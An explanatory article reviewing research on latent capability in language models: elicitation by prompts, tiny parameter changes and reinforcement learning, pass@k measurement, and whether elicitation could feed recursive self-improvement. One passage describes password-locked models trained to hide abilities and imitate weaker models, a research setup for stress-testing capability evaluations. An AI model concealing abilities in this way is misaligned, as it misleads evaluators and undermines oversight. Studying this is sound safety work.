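# Latent capability in language models, and whether drawing it out could drive self-improvement

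## What latent capability, elicitation and recursive self-improvement mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers do not choose each of its abilities. They train it on an enormous body of writing and then test what it can do, and the first tests are often misleading. For example, a model may fail most of a set of school mathematics problems when someone simply types them in, but solve most of them after a short prompt with worked examples, which is far too little to have taught it mathematics. Researchers call such an ability latent, and any method of bringing it out elicitation.

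Developers who test models for dangerous abilities have reason to care about what a first try misses. Hidden ability also matters for recursive self-improvement, an idea that goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently capable machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. If existing models have a lot of hidden ability, and AI systems can draw it out, part of that process might happen in those models before the next big training run. A loose precedent in human history is cumulative culture, in which knowledge grows over generations because people keep and improve what others found, with no matching change in the brain.

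### From raw text to a working system

In pretraining, a developer adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it better at predicting the next piece of text across terabytes of writing. The result is a base model. A base model may answer a question or follow it with more questions, since both are plausible ways for the text to continue.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of the desired output. Fine-tuning is called distillation when the examples come from a slower or stronger process, such as a larger model, and the aim is for the model to produce the same output directly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem, a program scores the answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and training makes outputs like those that scored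 1 more likely. It needs no example answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define the goal as maximising the expected reward over a set of problems, and note that the method scales well because it needs no hand labelling.

A scaffold is the software around a model. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call it a harness in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, and include standing instructions, tools, memory and the code that determines when to stop. A model becomes an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory instead of being called once.

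A verifier judges whether an output is good. The term commonly covers test suites, people and other models, but Chen and colleagues reserve it for checkers that come with guarantees, such as proof checkers, and call fallible ones judges. Models can also check their own answers, to the extent that they judge answers better than they produce them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap.

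### Latent capability as a matter of cost

An ability is latent if bringing it out takes far less data and computation than teaching it would. The definition needs this comparison because behaviour alone cannot show whether an ability is latent or absent. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a latent ability and a model without the ability can get identical scores when simply asked to do the task.

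Their measure of the cost works like this. Alice has a set of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions and an identical copy of Alice's model. Alice sends the answers one by one, in a code based on the model's own predictions, so an answer the model already expects takes few bits and a surprising one takes many. After each answer both of them train their copies on it. At the end, one adds up the bits Alice sent and subtracts what the finished model would need for the same number of fresh examples:

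excess description length = bits sent during training − n × (bits per fresh answer afterwards)

The remainder is the information that training put into the weights and that carries over to new cases. If the training answers are random, this amount is about zero however long training lasts, because the model gets no better at predicting new answers. It can also be very small for a latent ability. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all fair replies. A model that can already produce all three may need only one example to show which kind is wanted, but one example would not teach addition to a model that couldn't add. *Bits That Count* applied the measure to tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning and found that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable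 performance. The amount depends on the training method as well as the model, so comparisons only make sense with the method held fixed.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures the effort of elicitation differently, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, some training data or a set of weight changes, so very different methods can be compared on one scale. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, none of the three pretrained models tested got more than 29.6% right unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a paragraph of text, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. As a control, the researchers also tried adapting a smaller model of the same family from random weights.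 Its best score was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining, so the arithmetic ability clearly did not come from the adaptation.

Elicitation methods vary in how much computation they need. A better-worded prompt needs the least, followed by a prompt with worked examples, then fine-tuning on a small set of examples or training a small add-on to the weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained as few as 10 to 100 parameters and still recovered up to half of a performance gap. A long reinforcement learning run needs the most. One participant in an online discussion estimated that xAI used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pretraining.

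Researchers don't agree on where elicitation stops and teaching begins on this spectrum. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts an ability as latent only if prompting or steering (nudging a model's internal activity while it runs) can reveal it, and as absent if it needs training. That rule is clear, but it puts an ability that one training example unlocks in the same class as one that needs a million. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't draw a line because they see no principled place for one. Part of the difficulty is that the answer depends on the score required. On the same mathematics task where a few hundred bytes were enough for most of the gains, one of their models needed about 6.2 gigabytes before it stopped improving, so most of an ability can be latent while the rest is not.

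Long reinforcement learning runs complicate this further, because a run might use a huge amount of computation and mostly make reliable what the base model already did occasionally. It seems best to treat whether a capability is latent as a matter of degree, and to ask what resources each gain required.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance as used and its performance under the best elicitation method available. Any measured gap is a lower bound, because someone may later find a better method. Some researchers express the improvement from elicitation as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match it.

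### What a success proves and a failure does not

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is pass@1. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

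pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average (p = 0.01), the chance that it fails all of k = 256 attempts is 0.99^256, or about 8%, so pass@256 is about 92%. A test that allowed one attempt would almost always record a failure. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the source of the standard method for estimating pass@k, shows three programming problems on which one model's success rates per attempt were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The model would have about a 72% chance of solving the third problem at least once in 256 attempts.

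The pass@k for a set of problems is found by applying the formula to each problem and then averaging the results. Averaging the success rates first can give a different answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that solves every problem half the time with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts per problem the first reaches 99.9% while the second stays at 50%. At least by this measure, only the first model has latent capability that better sampling or training could bring out.

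A correct solution to a hard problem proves that the model can produce one, unless it was a lucky guess, which is a serious concern when few answers are possible. Dragoi and colleagues examined a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Blind guessing among 30 values would succeed at least once in 256 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. If a model has any chance of success on each attempt, pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. Dragoi and colleagues therefore prefer to count the problems that a model solves in at least some fixed share of its attempts. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in programming, since hardly any program passes a full set of tests by accident. In mathematics, researchers can check the working. Yue and colleagues did this for 25 grade-school problems that a base model solved in less than 5% of attempts, and found at least one valid line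 of reasoning for 24 of them.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) handles the same difficulty by setting two thresholds on p, one near zero below which success is practically impossible and a higher one above which success is reliable. Much of what people call latent capability lies between the two.

Failure is weaker evidence, partly because the number of attempts is limited. A model that fails 256 times out of 256 could still have a true success rate of about 1.2%, since a rate that high produces such a run one time in twenty. More attempts lower that figure but never bring it to zero. The more fundamental reason is that p depends on the prompt and scaffold as well as the model, and changing the prompt can move it from almost zero to almost 1. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* demonstrates this with models trained to show certain abilities only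 when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Someone without the password could sample for a very long time and wrongly conclude that the ability was missing. Those models are artificial, but *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have also drawn latent capabilities out of ordinary models, sometimes long after release.

### Two meanings of "overhang"

Writers often call unused ability an overhang, and they use the word for two different things.

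In the online essay *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, latent capability means ability that nobody has yet managed to bring out. The essay argues that companies move on to the next generation of models before anyone has properly studied the current one, so each model can do more than its makers have discovered. It argues that a safety rule that takes effect at some measured level of ability may therefore take effect too late. Commenters were sceptical about how much latent capability there is. One thought it had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had already drawn out much of what was easy to reach. Another reported seeing models fail for reasons that looked more like a lack of raw intelligence than poor elicitation.

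OpenAI uses "overhang" to mean known ability that goes unused. Its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) describes the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), published three days later, tried to measure this gap. OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working towards an answer, among subscribers to the same paid plan. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. Across more than 70 countries, the leading countries used three times as many per person as the lagging ones. Among monthly active users of OpenAI's enterprise product, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning. Osborne, the head of OpenAI's programme for governments, presented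 the findings alongside the World Economic Forum in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), and warned that countries which fall behind may find it difficult to catch up.

In *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, the German technology outlet heise online objected that the report equates heavy use of reasoning with productivity, and that OpenAI would gain most from heavier use. Both points are fair. The figures also compare users with one another, so they don't estimate the most a model could do, as OpenAI concedes in a note. If every subscriber used the models like a user at the 95th percentile, the overhang as OpenAI defines it would shrink a great deal, but the elicitation gap would stay the same.

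Undiscovered capability matters more for self-improvement than capability that is known but unused. OpenAI reports that its average employee uses 15 times as much reasoning as the typical subscriber, so AI labs probably leave less of the known capability unused than other users do.

### When self-improvement is recursive

Self-improvement is recursive when a system gets better at improving itself, not just at its tasks, according to a definition that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. For example, a model that trains itself to solve more algebra problems has improved, but the improvement is recursive only if the algebra helps with the next round of training.

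*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows the loop to consist of AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres, rather than just one program rewriting its own code, as long as the improvements from each cycle add to the capacity for the next. AI doing a growing share of research work does not meet that standard on its own.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement differently, as an AI system being able to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. In 2026 the company wrote, "We are not there yet". Autonomy and feedback can each occur without the other. A laboratory with no human researchers might still find each generation harder to improve than the last, and gains might compound in a laboratory full of people using good AI tools. Autonomy has more to do with who controls AI development than with how fast AI improves, which feedback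 determines.

AI systems can improve AI systems in three ways. One is for an agent to leave the model's weights fixed and write a scaffold that makes 256 attempts at each problem and tests each one. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the scaffold raises its success rate to 92%. However, it uses 256 times the computation on every problem, and the gain disappears if someone deletes the scaffold. Chen and colleagues sort such methods by how long their effects last. A revised answer lasts only until the task ends, whereas changes to tools, stored skills and memory can accumulate.

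With light retraining, the system trains on the attempts that passed the test, which raises p itself, perhaps to one in two. The gain is then stored in the weights and takes little compute to use, but it is limited by the verifier's accuracy, because training also reinforces whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

Building a new model is the slow and expensive route. AI systems might write better training code, prepare better data or find a better design, and the developer would then run pretraining again. The new model can have abilities that the old weights did not hold in any useful form, as well as new latent abilities.

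The idea that drawing out latent capability could drive recursive self-improvement therefore rests on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that models hold a lot of latent capability. The second is that AI systems can bring it out themselves, which includes choosing the problems and judging the results, work that people still do in many published experiments. The third, and most demanding, is that doing so makes those systems better at bringing out more. A model can go from 30% to 70% on school mathematics without getting any better at designing prompts, tests or training runs. For gains to compound through elicitation alone, some of the ability that emerges must be ability at that work, and enough latent capability must remain for the next round.

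## How little training is needed to bring out an ability

The main reason to think that models hold a lot of latent capability is that a very small change to a model can produce a large gain. Such a change is too small to contain the skill itself, so most of the skill must already have been in the model. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues applied this view to post-training as a whole in their superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which kind of answer to give.

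### Counting the bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues turn the inference into a subtraction. Write C(T | model) for their measure of effort, the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on task T using the model's weights, and C(T) for the same length without the model. The difference is the information that the model holds about the task:

I(T; model) = C(T) − C(T | model)

In one experiment, a base model with 7 billion parameters translated English into French with a score of 22.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. A program of 3,992 bits, or about 500 bytes, raised the score to 34.4. A French dictionary would not fit in 500 bytes, so nearly all of the ability must come from the base model's weights.

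Any working program puts an upper limit on C(T | model), and finding a shorter one later would only strengthen the conclusion. C(T) cannot be measured, because that would require finding the shortest program that translates French without a language model. The argument therefore depends on judging that the skill is complex. That judgement is safe for translation, but a task such as answering in capital letters has a short program of its own, so achieving it with a small change does not show that the model had a latent ability.

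The length also doesn't measure the work of finding the program. A safe's combination is only a few digits long, but a burglar may need thousands of tries to find it. A tiny change is therefore good evidence that an ability was already in the weights, but much weaker evidence that bringing it out took little work.

In a few experiments, the researchers knew beforehand whether the ability was there. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, a few demonstrations were often enough to bring back abilities hidden behind a password. Donoway and colleagues describe the opposite manipulation, in which researchers took a task that a model would have had to learn from scratch and first taught it an underlying skill, such as multiplication. The information needed to learn the task then fell by a factor of about 10 to 100, as if the model already half knew it. This is probably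 the best support for the inference, because only the model's prior knowledge changed.

### A handful of parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned copy. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the gap. Recovery followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters grew, and the same kind of curve fitted different task formats, model sizes and model families.

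Numbers chosen at random can close as much as half the gap, so the ability can't depend on finding one particular part of the model. But half is the best case, and that fraction doesn't show how large the gap was.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went smaller still by designing the change carefully. The usual small add-on, called LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

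W′ = W + AB

Even at its smallest setting, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters for an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family. TinyLoRA instead takes the strongest directions already present in a weight matrix, mixes them through fixed random matrices, and trains only the few numbers that set the mix. Many layers can share the same numbers.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached 91% on the GSM8K school mathematics problems after reinforcement learning with 13 such numbers. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, enough to store 26 letters of text.

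The size of the gain on GSM8K is less clear, because Morris and colleagues give the model's starting score as 76% in their text but as 88.2% in their table of results, where 76.0% belongs to a smaller model. The gain was either about 15 points or less than four. Across six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder than GSM8K, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trainable parameters, to 53.2% with 196, and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters thus gave about two thirds of the gain from full training. The starting model had already been through post-training, so some of the ability brought out may have come from that stage rather than from pretraining.

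Training 120 parameters with reinforcement learning raised the model's score on GSM8K to 95%, while fine-tuning the same number on worked solutions raised it only to 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because worked solutions contain details irrelevant to correctness, such as phrasing, and fine-tuning pushes the model to reproduce them all. In reinforcement learning, each attempt receives a single bit of reward, so over many attempts the features associated with correct answers are reinforced and the effects of the others cancel out.

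That run also shows that a small change to a model can take many attempts to find. The model tried each of 7,500 problems four times in each of three passes, so training used up to 90,000 graded attempts to set 208 bits.

Other researchers have looked at what such a small change does inside the model. In work published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, they fitted a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and recovered 73–90% of the reasoning performance that full fine-tuning gives. The LoRA became active during behaviours specific to reasoning, which fits the idea that it switches on a way of working while the rest of the network does the arithmetic.

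### A handful of examples

The older evidence concerns the amount of training data. Zhou and colleagues found that 1,000 examples were enough to train a base model to follow instructions well. In 2025, Ye and colleagues reported in the LIMO paper that roughly the same number was enough for mathematical reasoning, and later work has lowered that number. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked solutions were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

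DeepSeek R1, a specialised reasoning model, wrote those 29 solutions, so the gain could be distillation from a better model and have little to do with the student's own latent ability. But the same training did little for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions, and in some cases made them worse, even though they got better at predicting solutions of this kind. If the solutions were enough to teach the skill, the smaller models should have learned some of it. The larger model may still have learned something new from R1, perhaps the habit of working at length before answering, but it's much less plausible that it learned mathematics from 29 examples.

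One example can show a model which kind of reply is wanted, as Donoway and colleagues point out with "What is 2 + 2?". Suppose a model gives equal probability to 1,024 ways of reading a task, and an example fits only one of them. The example removes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of uncertainty, even if its answer is a plain yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit on average, but surprising answers carry more, and this one was very surprising. *Bits That Count* found that in many cases a few bits from a single example were enough to unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance.

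Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis, including Raghavendra and colleagues and Nathan Lambert, point out that performance on many tasks keeps rising long after the first few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this, because in their account the size of the program needed to adapt a model depends on the score required. An Olmo 3 base model with 32 billion parameters reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program the size of one small image file, and far larger programs hardly improved on that. The 7-billion-parameter version needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score. After ordinary post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits did little to improve the same model's score.

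On this account, post-training mostly takes performance that could already be reached with some effort and makes it available with almost none. But in the paper's own data, post-training did more than that. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best GSM8K score that any program reached was 58.4% before post-training and 82.8% after it. The post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the jump. Still, it is hard to describe a 24-point gain as a change of style when no adaptation of the base model had matched it.

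### One problem, or rewards that mean nothing

Reinforcement learning can work with even less data. Morris and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Wang and colleagues that, in certain settings, a single training problem is enough. The model still gets a lot of feedback, because it makes new attempts at the problem at every step and each attempt is graded. With eight attempts per step, for example, a run of 500 steps would produce 4,000 graded attempts. But they are all attempts at the same problem, which can hardly contain the knowledge needed for the rest of mathematics.

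Shao and colleagues found that some models improved at mathematics even when rewards were unrelated to correctness, and in some cases when wrong answers were more likely to earn them. One explanation is clipping, a feature of the training method that limits how far a single update can move the model and may favour behaviour the model already tends towards. Another is that a model that is usually right will mostly have right answers reinforced, even if rewards are random. Yan and colleagues suspect that test problems had leaked into the models' training data.

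Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released snapshots from throughout its training. They generated their own arithmetic word problems and trained each snapshot for 500 steps, with either correct or random rewards. The outcome depended on how far pretraining had gone:

- After 34 billion tokens of text, neither kind of reward helped. The mean gains were 0.4 and 0.5 points.
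- After 3.9 trillion tokens, near the end of pretraining, the model still solved only 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random ones 4.3.
- A further 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a stage that uses more selective and task-focused text, the model started at 13.5%. Random rewards now added 26.8 points on average, because four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

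The first result shows a limit on elicitation. At 34 billion tokens, the model had no latent ability to bring out, although the same method later worked very well. Low accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because two snapshots that both scored 3.5% before training reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

To test whether the explanation was the answers or the model being trained, Mao and colleagues took one snapshot from before mid-training began and one from after, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs, on answers the earlier snapshot had written, the later snapshot gained an average of 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. On answers the later snapshot had written, the later one gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. Both snapshots had the same supply of lucky right answers, so that supply can't explain why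 the later one gained more.

A plausible explanation is that random rewards change the weights more or less at random, and that in some models such changes often lead to much better settings. If so, those settings must be common near the starting point. The best of eight runs reached 77.5%, and picking one run out of eight takes only log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the right answers. By the counting argument, this is about the strongest evidence of latent ability possible.

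The gain from random rewards is also unreliable. Across twelve mid-training snapshots, their mean effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three snapshots.

### Labels the model supplies itself

Training a model on coin-toss labels is impractical because many runs fail, and someone has to know the answers to tell which. Unsupervised elicitation is more practical, and it matters for self-improvement because no person or stronger model has to supply the labels. The best-known method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other. Wen and colleagues, who developed the method, then trained the base model on those labels. On several datasets, this worked about as well as training on the true labels.

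In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues investigated which part of the method made it effective. Their models had to judge whether a proposed answer was true. On Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses, one example with a random label brought a model within a percentage point of what several correctly labelled examples achieved. The example apparently helped by showing the model what the task looked like, and its label hardly mattered. Labels mattered more on GSM8K, where the model reached about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones. Simple tricks closed most of the gap in such cases. For example, the researchers fed the model's own predictions back as examples, or allowed at most one of several conflicting answers to count as true.

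These results have limits. When Shrivastava and colleagues used the full training sets, which were over ten times larger, true labels gave about 10 points more. Their unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, or fell to 50–55%, close to guessing. They also had trouble reproducing coherence maximisation. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had finished a batch of 256.

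*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) later had more success using the method to make models answer as members of particular groups would. On one survey dataset, accuracy was 71.7% with examples the model had labelled itself and 71.2% with human-labelled examples. Labels that were equally accurate but less coherent did worse, so coherence seems to help the model recognise which point of view is wanted, though it can't supply one the model lacks. Accuracy rose substantially for Turkey and Jordan, showed no significant gain for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil.

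A popular misconception can be coherent, so coherence doesn't guarantee that an answer to a factual question is true. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) introduced datasets in which some feature other than truth stood out, or in which true and false examples were out of balance. Every existing method the researchers tried did significantly worse on these datasets, and combining several methods helped only sometimes. An AI system that relied on its own coherent labels would be least reliable on questions where it already held a misconception.

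### Memory, format and the choice of model

Leaked test problems are a serious concern for all of this work. If a benchmark's questions and answers were in the pretraining text, a small change might only prompt the model to recall them. That recall would be a latent ability in a sense, but it wouldn't help with new problems. The concern is mainly about Qwen, the model family behind many of the most dramatic results. Morris and colleagues found that Llama needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to reach the same performance, and that it barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. They mention evidence that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, though differences in design could also explain the gap.

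The results on OLMo-2 weaken this objection but don't remove it. Mao and colleagues wrote new problems, so the model could not have memorised the answers. But large gains from random rewards first appeared just after the developers had switched to training on task-focused text, and the model may have seen many problems of the same type by then. Random rewards could therefore have brought out an ability that the developers had put in shortly before.

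Much of the gain may also come from changes in how the model answers. A model that can do the arithmetic but replies too briefly, or puts its result in the wrong place, will score badly until someone corrects the habit. Morris and colleagues suggest that training their 13 parameters may mostly have taught the model to write longer answers. Mao and colleagues found similar evidence when they replaced every training question with meaningless random text and gave random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no run got above 23%. Because the questions contained no mathematics and the rewards carried no information, the training can only have changed how the model responds when asked for mathematics.

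Anyone testing whether training taught a model new mathematics should discount such gains heavily. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, because a model picks up format quickly and this can look like a burst of learning. If the goal is a more useful system, the gains can count in full, because a model that reasons at length solves problems it fails when it answers briefly.

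The evidence extends beyond mathematics. *Bits That Count* reports the same contrast between eliciting and teaching in reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following, and random rewards also helped later OLMo-2 snapshots with short Python programs. But all of these tasks are short, and nearly all have an answer that a program can check. None of the experiments involved eliciting the skills needed to improve an AI system, such as choosing which experiment to run next or noticing that a promising result is an error.

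## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

A very small change to a model can't contain a whole skill, so a skill that appears after one must already have been in the model. This argument doesn't apply to ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts billions of weights over hundreds of steps. Such training could teach the model something new, or it could just make the model do reliably what it already did occasionally. Since 2025, researchers have argued about which of these happens. The answer matters for self-improvement because gains in reliability stop once the model succeeds every time, whereas a new ability could lead to others.

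### One training step

Most of the experiments in this dispute use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. One step goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, typically 8 or 16.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
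4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

If one answer in a group of eight is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct answer then has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Evolution Reasoner* that the same advantage applies to every token in an answer, so training also reinforces any bad step in a solution that happens to end correctly.

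If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight are right. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often a group of G answers contains both kinds. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance is

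1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

When a model generates eight answers to a problem, the chance that at least one is correct is about 99% if it solves the problem half the time, 8% if it solves it once in a hundred attempts, and less than 0.1% if it solves it once in ten thousand.

In its plain form, the method can learn from a problem only after the model has solved it at least once unaided. But practice on easier problems may still raise the model's chance of solving one it has never solved, because it uses the same weights for all problems. Much of the dispute is about how often this happens.

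### Base models catch up when they get enough attempts

Yue and colleagues started the dispute in 2025 by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics they mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They gave each model up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per problem.

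In one run on Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 on held-out problems rose from 10.2% to 25.1% after 150 training steps and 28.3% after 450, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3% and then to 63.9%.

Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed. They concluded that this kind of training doesn't give a model reasoning abilities beyond those of its base model.

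Model size doesn't seem to cause the limit. Yue and colleagues tested a model distilled from DeepSeek R1, and it scored well above its base model at every k. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) similarly compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using one starting model and one dataset. Fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four.

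A smaller check in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It used 29 school mathematics problems that a model answered incorrectly before reinforcement learning, when it always chose its most likely next token, but correctly afterwards. When the model without reinforcement learning sampled 64 answers to each problem, it solved all 29.

The gain in pass@1 still matters, because someone who can't check answers can use a model that is right most of the time but not one that is right once in a hundred attempts.

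### Which choices the trained model makes differently

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which changes in a model's writing raise its scores. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model, for 460 steps, or about 470,000 graded answers. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, pass@1 rose from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then tried to reproduce that gain by changing how the original model generates text.

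If reinforcement learning only makes likely answers more likely, the same effect should be possible without training. Power sampling attempts this by raising the probability of each whole answer under the base model to a power, here the fourth, and choosing answers in proportion to the result. An answer twice as likely as another then becomes 16 times as likely. Lowering the sampling temperature is cruder because it favors likely tokens more strongly at each step without considering what could follow them. Nobody can list every possible answer, so power sampling writes a draft in blocks, repeatedly proposes changes, and accepts or rejects them based on how probable they make the text.

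Karan and Du, who proposed power sampling for this purpose in 2025, reported results close to those of GRPO on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller effect. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the base model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On the 2024 AIME problems, power sampling scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 16.7% for always taking the most likely token. Power sampling also raised the share of AIME answers that never reached a final result from 12.2% to 22.4%. Zhang and colleagues tried only one power and one limit on answer length, so a better sampler might recover more of the gain from reinforcement learning. Still, simple sharpening seems to be a poor explanation for that gain on hard problems.

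Using some of the trained model's tokens worked far better. At every step, both models predicted the next token from the same text. If their most likely tokens matched, the base model sampled the token as usual. Otherwise, the trained model's token was used. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but pass@1 rose to 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

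Training changed more than 4% of the model's behaviour. A language model chooses each token based on all the text so far, so a single borrowed token can change everything the base model writes after it. With the borrowed tokens, answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248 and close to the trained model's 6,504. Many of the remaining tokens probably involved little choice, such as the end of a word or the next symbol in an equation.

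An answer also contained about 250 borrowed tokens, and the full trained model generated each one from the problem and the work so far. These tokens varied from problem to problem, unlike the 13 numbers in the experiment by Morris and colleagues, so the trained model could have contributed a lot even though the percentage was low.

Every mixed answer began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with "Alright" and write the rest itself, pass@1 rose to 13.23%, which accounts for 35% of the gain. The word contains no mathematics, so that part of the gain is elicitation. Its exact size is uncertain because the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run, and starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%.

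The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points but were harder to imitate. About three quarters of those that Zhang and colleagues examined were ordinary changes of wording. The trained model also wrote "Wait" much more often than the base model, usually before checking a step, but a rule that forced "Wait" at typical places cut pass@1 to 4.48%. A simple classifier could predict from the base model's uncertainty where the two models would differ most, but choosing what to write there was harder. When the base model used its own most probable token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening, it reached only 14.74%.

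Zhang and colleagues then ran all three systems again with many more attempts. The table gives the percentage of the 120 problems solved:

| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

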